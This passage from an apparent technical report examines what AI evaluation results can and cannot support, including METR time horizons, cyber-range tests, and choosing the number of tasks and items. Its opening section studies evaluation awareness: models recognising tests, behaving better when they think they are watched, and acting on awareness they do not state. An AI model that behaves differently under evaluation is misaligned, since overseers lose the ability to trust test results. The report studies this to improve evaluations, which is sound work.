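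Other researchers have suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, discusses an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model, including cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. But a model might also use the same activity to recognise misuse in deployment. Suppressing it would then make the model behave worse in both settings, and the original test results would not overstate how well the model behaves in deployment.

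Several findings suggest that noticing a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared detection, behaviour and controllability across 37 open models. Only one of 15 correlations between its experiments was significant, so a model's skill at spotting tests is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes.

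Researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that stated awareness of being tested inflates measured safety in newer open models, according to Ram Bharadwaj's summary. Behaviour also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries.

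These results are hard to turn into a correction for the developer's 4%. Suppose its model mentions being in a test on 20% of items. If the model behaved normally on the other 80%, the developer could count the 20% as failures and state a limit of 24% for the tested items in deployment. But the model may also recognise tests without mentioning them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring outputs will miss models that act on awareness they don't express.

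### Restoring the missing assumptions

A developer can restore exchangeability between tested items and deployment items by making tests indistinguishable from use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute checks the realism of its tests against records of its own staff using Claude Code. The case study distinguishes suspicion caused by an unusual task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A task that arouses suspicion in testing will also do so in deployment, so the result is still representative as long as the mix of tasks is the same. The developer therefore needs to remove only the cues that come from the test environment.

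Removing those cues is difficult. One approach is to take a real conversation, delete the last messages and let the new model continue it. When Li and colleagues did this, traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the classifications, even after they had replaced nine messages. Making the setting more realistic may not help if the task is implausible, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that plausibility matters more than realism. Even if a developer finds no cues, there may be some that its methods can't detect.

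Examining the model's internals restores a different assumption, that the evaluator knows which results came from a model that had recognised the test. The evaluator could set those results aside, or suppress the recognition and rerun the items. Setting results aside works only if the probe used to detect recognition is accurate, and rerunning works only if the suppression removes recognition and changes nothing else. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's intervention on Opus 4.6 reduced stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on unstated awareness. Mahran adds that a clean reading from a probe that can't distinguish two internal states doesn't show that the model treats them alike.

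Randomly auditing the hospital's letters after release restores exchangeability without realistic tests or access to the model's internals. In the example with δ = 0.2, checking 14 random letters gives a 95% chance of including one that meets the condition, whereas the same chance takes 300,000 test items. But an audit can't reveal a condition that hasn't come up yet.

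## What do current evaluation suites support, and how could they support more?

A random audit can begin only once the hospital uses the model. Until then, developers, regulators and buyers have to rely on evaluation suites. The claims these suites support depend on how many tasks they contain and whether the published error bars account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

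METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of problems and then has AI agents attempt the same problems. Most of the problems are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the estimate comes from fitting the curve

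$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the time a problem takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer.

METR calls each problem a task, but by this report's definitions it is an item. METR also groups similar problems, such as making crosswords of different sizes, into families, which are closer to tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the current suite has 228 problems in 79 families. Each problem's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 problems counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times.

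METR calculates the error bars by resampling its own data at three levels:

1. Draw 79 families at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others are missing.
2. Within each drawn family, draw problems in the same way.
3. Within each drawn problem, draw from the model's runs, of which there are usually six to eight.
4. Fit the curve again and record the horizon.

After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Step 1 resamples whole families, so the interval accounts for chance in which families the suite contains. If METR had resampled only the runs, the interval would reflect only the model's randomness on these 228 problems.

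### Why one interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 problems took people 16 hours or more. METR has since warned on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A simplified calculation shows how much can depend on five problems. Suppose a model solves 85% of one-hour problems, and the five longest problems take 16 hours each. If it solves three of the five, a curve through 85% at one hour and 60% at 16 hours reaches 50% at 37 hours. If it solves two of the five, the curve reaches 50% at 9.5 hours. A single problem therefore changes the horizon by a factor of four. (METR fits all the results at once, so one problem has less influence than this.)

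Resampling routinely produces such changes. If the five long problems belong to five different families, about 4% of resamples draw them at most once in total, and about 6% draw them nine times or more. The upper end of the interval is also an extrapolation, because the suite has no problem longer than 30 hours.

When a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest problems, the estimate depends even on very easy problems. METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every problem shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. This happened because occasional failures on easy problems make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer problem length. Leaving out the public problems reduced the same model's horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of the five public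 RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public problems.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives the published interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. To find an upper limit, METR needs problems that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Adding long problems helps, and the intervals narrowed when METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 problems, which raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

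### Which gap the interval covers

METR's interval covers the item gap and part of the task gap. It estimates how much the horizon might change if METR built another suite the same way, with different task families of the same general kind. It doesn't cover the gap between such families and other work.

Nguyen and Fithian make this limit explicit by formally defining a model's horizon relative to a distribution of problems, so the horizon depends on which distribution is used. METR did not draw its task families at random from a list of software work, and in a post on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges that the distribution behind the suite is not well defined. METR also says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds problems that models can't yet solve but may be able to solve in one or two years.

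METR is unusually open about how its problems differ from real work. Kwa and colleagues list five differences:

- A program scores every answer, which limits how open-ended a problem can be.
- The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few problems require careful use of a limited resource.
- Single mistakes are rarely costly.
- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the model changes them.

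All five could matter to the hospital. A letter has no automatic score, and one wrong dose can be very costly.

The human times also come from people who are new to the work. On a few real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore compares a two-hour problem to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Horizons can also be far shorter in other domains. METR's post on limitations reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision.

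Newer comparisons also show that the gap outside METR's interval can be large. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer problems and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's data on its internal tasks show horizons growing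 far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. These comparisons use different tasks and different standards of success, so they can't supply a correction factor.

### Human time as a description of difficulty

Applying a time horizon to an untested task assumes that the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for a model. Smoothness guarantees require a description of each task, and here that description is a single number. Human time predicts difficulty reasonably well across METR's suite as a whole, but it leaves out much else that affects difficulty. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On problems that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell from the horizon which of these groups a particular two-hour task belongs to.

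Difficulty for AI doesn't rise uniformly with human time either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated it for each problem and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's post mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly track working time.

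The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the problems, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. In a research note, METR estimates that 80% of these values are within a factor of four of the truth. The published intervals don't include this error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

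METR's data support claims about trends better than claims about a single model. Choosing easier problems raises every model's horizon, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between models on the same suite. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of only 166 to 240 days. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. The trend, too, applies only to problems like those in the suite.

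### Ten attempts at one network

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where an attack takes 32 steps. In one test, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in a later test the count was 6 of 10.

If the runs are independent, the exact 95% interval for the completion rate is 7% to 65% in the earlier test and 26% to 88% in the later one. The improvement may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. If the true rate had not changed and nine of the twenty runs were complete, at least six of those nine would fall in the later ten 18% of the time.

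A single complete run proves, with no sampling assumption, that a model can carry out the attack on this range. Failure is much less informative, since ten failed runs would be compatible with a completion rate of up to 26%.

For predicting results on a different network, the range counts as one task, so n is 1. If the two networks are exchangeable, the only distribution-free guarantee is that the completion rate on the new network will be no higher than on the tested one, with a probability of at least 50%. A thousand more runs on the same range would not improve this guarantee, because n would still be 1.

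The 32 steps don't count as 32 tasks either, because the attacker reaches a later step only after completing earlier ones. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability, a completion rate of 30% would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step, and 60% would imply 98.4%. On a network with 64 such steps, the completion rates would be 9% and 36%. But the rate would be zero if the new network had a single defence that the model could never get past, and the ten runs provide no evidence about whether such a defence exists.

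### Tasks as a sample or as a fixed list

The error bars on the developer's average of 4% depend on the claim. For these five tasks alone, the 5,000 items give a 95% interval of about plus or minus half a percentage point. If the tasks are a sample from an environment, even the earlier interval of plus or minus 2.8 points is too narrow.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on their 99 programming problems, running each model five times on each problem. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent, as many evaluators would, typically gave an interval half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. The same interval was twice as wide as it should be for a claim about the same 99 problems, because it counted the stable differences between problems as noise. Twelve of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable when the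 intervals were suited to new problems.

Miller's clustered standard errors treat groups of questions as a sample, and METR's resampling does the same for families of problems. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework fits Bayesian hierarchical models, which can also treat tasks as a sample. But the institute's ten runs on one range support only a claim about that fixed task.

In the system cards that laboratories publish with new models, an interval for the variation between runs of a fixed benchmark reflects only the model's randomness on those items. An interval based on the standard error across items also applies to similar items, but neither interval applies to new tasks. If a card lists scores on twenty benchmarks without an assumption about how the laboratory chose them, the scores support twenty separate claims, one about each benchmark.

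Many research papers report even less. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers. Fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, and between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on how the audit coded them.

Anand also identifies a source of error that more items can't remove. For open-ended work such as discharge letters, evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and a judge may consistently favour some systems over others. With one judge, the *reliability* of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between systems, approaches

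$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

as the number of items grows. Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems. On MT-Bench, a suite of chat prompts, this ceiling was 0.80 for a panel of six current judges and 0.60 for a wider panel of nine. Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.99. But the hospital needs to know how often letters fail, and a choice between two letters doesn't show whether either is fit to send.

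### How many items per task?

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between more tasks and more items per task. Suppose a new task costs $c_t$ to set up and each item costs $c_i$. With n tasks of m items, the total cost is $n(c_t+mc_i)$. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of risk between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of results within a task, the earlier formula for the variance of the overall score becomes

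$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

For a fixed budget, the best m minimises the product of cost and variance, in which n cancels out. Two terms of this product depend on m. One is $m\,c_i\sigma_b^2$, which grows with m, and the other is $c_t\sigma_w^2/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_i}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} .$$

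If a new task costs as much as 1,000 items and the variance within tasks is ten times the variance between them, the developer should use 100 items per task.

At these prices, five suites of 1,000 items cost as much as 10,000 items. With 100 items per suite, the same money would pay for nine tasks and reduce the variance of the average by 39%. If the model passed all nine, the upper limit on the share of failing tasks would fall from 45% to 28%, provided 100 items are enough to tell whether the model passes a task.

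The developer doesn't need to know the variances precisely. Using half or twice the best number of items raises the variance by only about 4%, though using ten times as many raises it by 67%. The developer's own failure rates suggest a variance ratio of about 38, which makes the best number about 200 items per task. The estimate of the variation between tasks is very rough, but its 95% interval, given earlier, still puts the best number between about 70 and 320, so 1,000 items per suite is too many at this cost ratio.

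Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for problems and repeated runs. On their benchmark, a second run was worthwhile once adding a new problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of a run, and five runs were best when it took about 88 times as much. They found a better reason to run each problem two or three times: with single runs, nobody can separate the variance between problems from the variance between runs of the same problem.

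The rule minimises the variance of an average. A guarantee in every environment depends only on the number of tasks, but cutting from 100 items per task to one would save the developer less than the price of one extra task, because nearly all the money already goes into setting tasks up.

Claims of very high reliability need many more tasks, however the tasks are split. METR's post estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse problems in each range of lengths. That is also about how many successes, with no failures, it takes to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Almost all of the problems would also have to be free of errors. If errors made 2% of them impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

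### Asking developers to predict results

In the examples so far, an evaluator measures a model and then extrapolates. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes testing whether developers can extrapolate well. A *prediction evaluation* could work as follows:

1. The developer submits a model and its evaluation results to a regulator.
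2. The regulator prepares further evaluations and describes them to the developer, who can't run them.
3. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each one.
4. Someone runs the evaluations, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer predicts the model's results little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing, impose stricter monitoring or block the release. Accuracy alone can mislead, though. A developer who guesses would get at least fifteen of twenty predictions right only 2% of the time, but one who always predicts success would get fifteen right if the model succeeds on fifteen of the tasks. Chan suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The regulator also has to consider the direction of errors, because overestimating a model's safety can do more harm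 than underestimating it. But if the regulator penalises only overestimates, developers will learn to always predict the worst.

Numerical forecasts would support a more precise guarantee. Suppose the developer forecasts the model's failure rate on 19 new tasks before seeing the results, and the actual rates exceed the forecasts by at most four percentage points. If the hospital's task is exchangeable with the 19, and the developer uses the same method to forecast 6% for discharge letters, the failure rate is at most 10% with coverage of 95%. This still takes 19 tasks, but unlike in an ordinary evaluation, each limit can reflect what the developer knows about the task, so easy tasks get low limits even if the model does badly on hard ones.

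A good record would show that a forecasting method works on tasks like the regulator's. In Chan's example, the new evaluations cover the same category of task as the old ones, so a good record on coding would not show that the developer can forecast results on medical letters. To test that, the regulator would have to draw the new tasks from the work that customers bring. A good record also would not show that the model is safe, since a developer can correctly predict that its model will fail.

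Nobody knows yet how accurate such forecasts can be. A developer knows far more about its own model than GPT-5 could learn from descriptions of benchmarks. But Chan acknowledges that people in general may predict evaluation results badly, and that a developer that doubts its results could run a wider range of evaluations.

### A statement for the hospital

The developer can now answer the hospital's question with a checkable statement. It should give the claim, the number of tasks, the sampling assumption, the permitted shift and the confidence. The table shows one statement based on the existing five suites, and another the developer could make if it drew twenty tasks at random from its list of forty customer tasks and the model did well on all twenty.

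| Part | Five existing suites | Twenty tasks drawn by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In a suite of 1,000 discharge letters, at most 9% would fail. | The model would fail more than 10 of 100 items on at most four of the forty listed tasks. |
| Number of tasks | 5, with 1,000 items each | 20, with 100 items each |
| Sampling assumption | Apart from the permitted shift, the letters are exchangeable with the five suites. The developer chose the suites itself, so it has no evidence for this. | None beyond the lottery, which someone else held after the developer had frozen the model. |
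| Permitted shift | A total variation distance of up to 0.1 between the environments of the suites and the letters. The figure is the developer's judgement. | None. The claim covers the list and its items as they stood on the day of the lottery. |
| Confidence | 73% coverage (83% without any shift) | 95% over repetitions of the lottery |

Both statements also assume that the model behaves the same in deployment as in tests. At the prices above, the lottery evaluation would cost a little over twice as much as the five suites.

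The hospital can use the lottery result only if discharge letters are on the list. It has a direct measurement if they were among the twenty tasks drawn, but if they are on the list and weren't drawn, they could be one of the four tasks on which the model fails too often. The developer could find out by collecting 100 discharge letters with known answers and running the model on them, which at these prices would cost about a ninth as much as the original evaluation.
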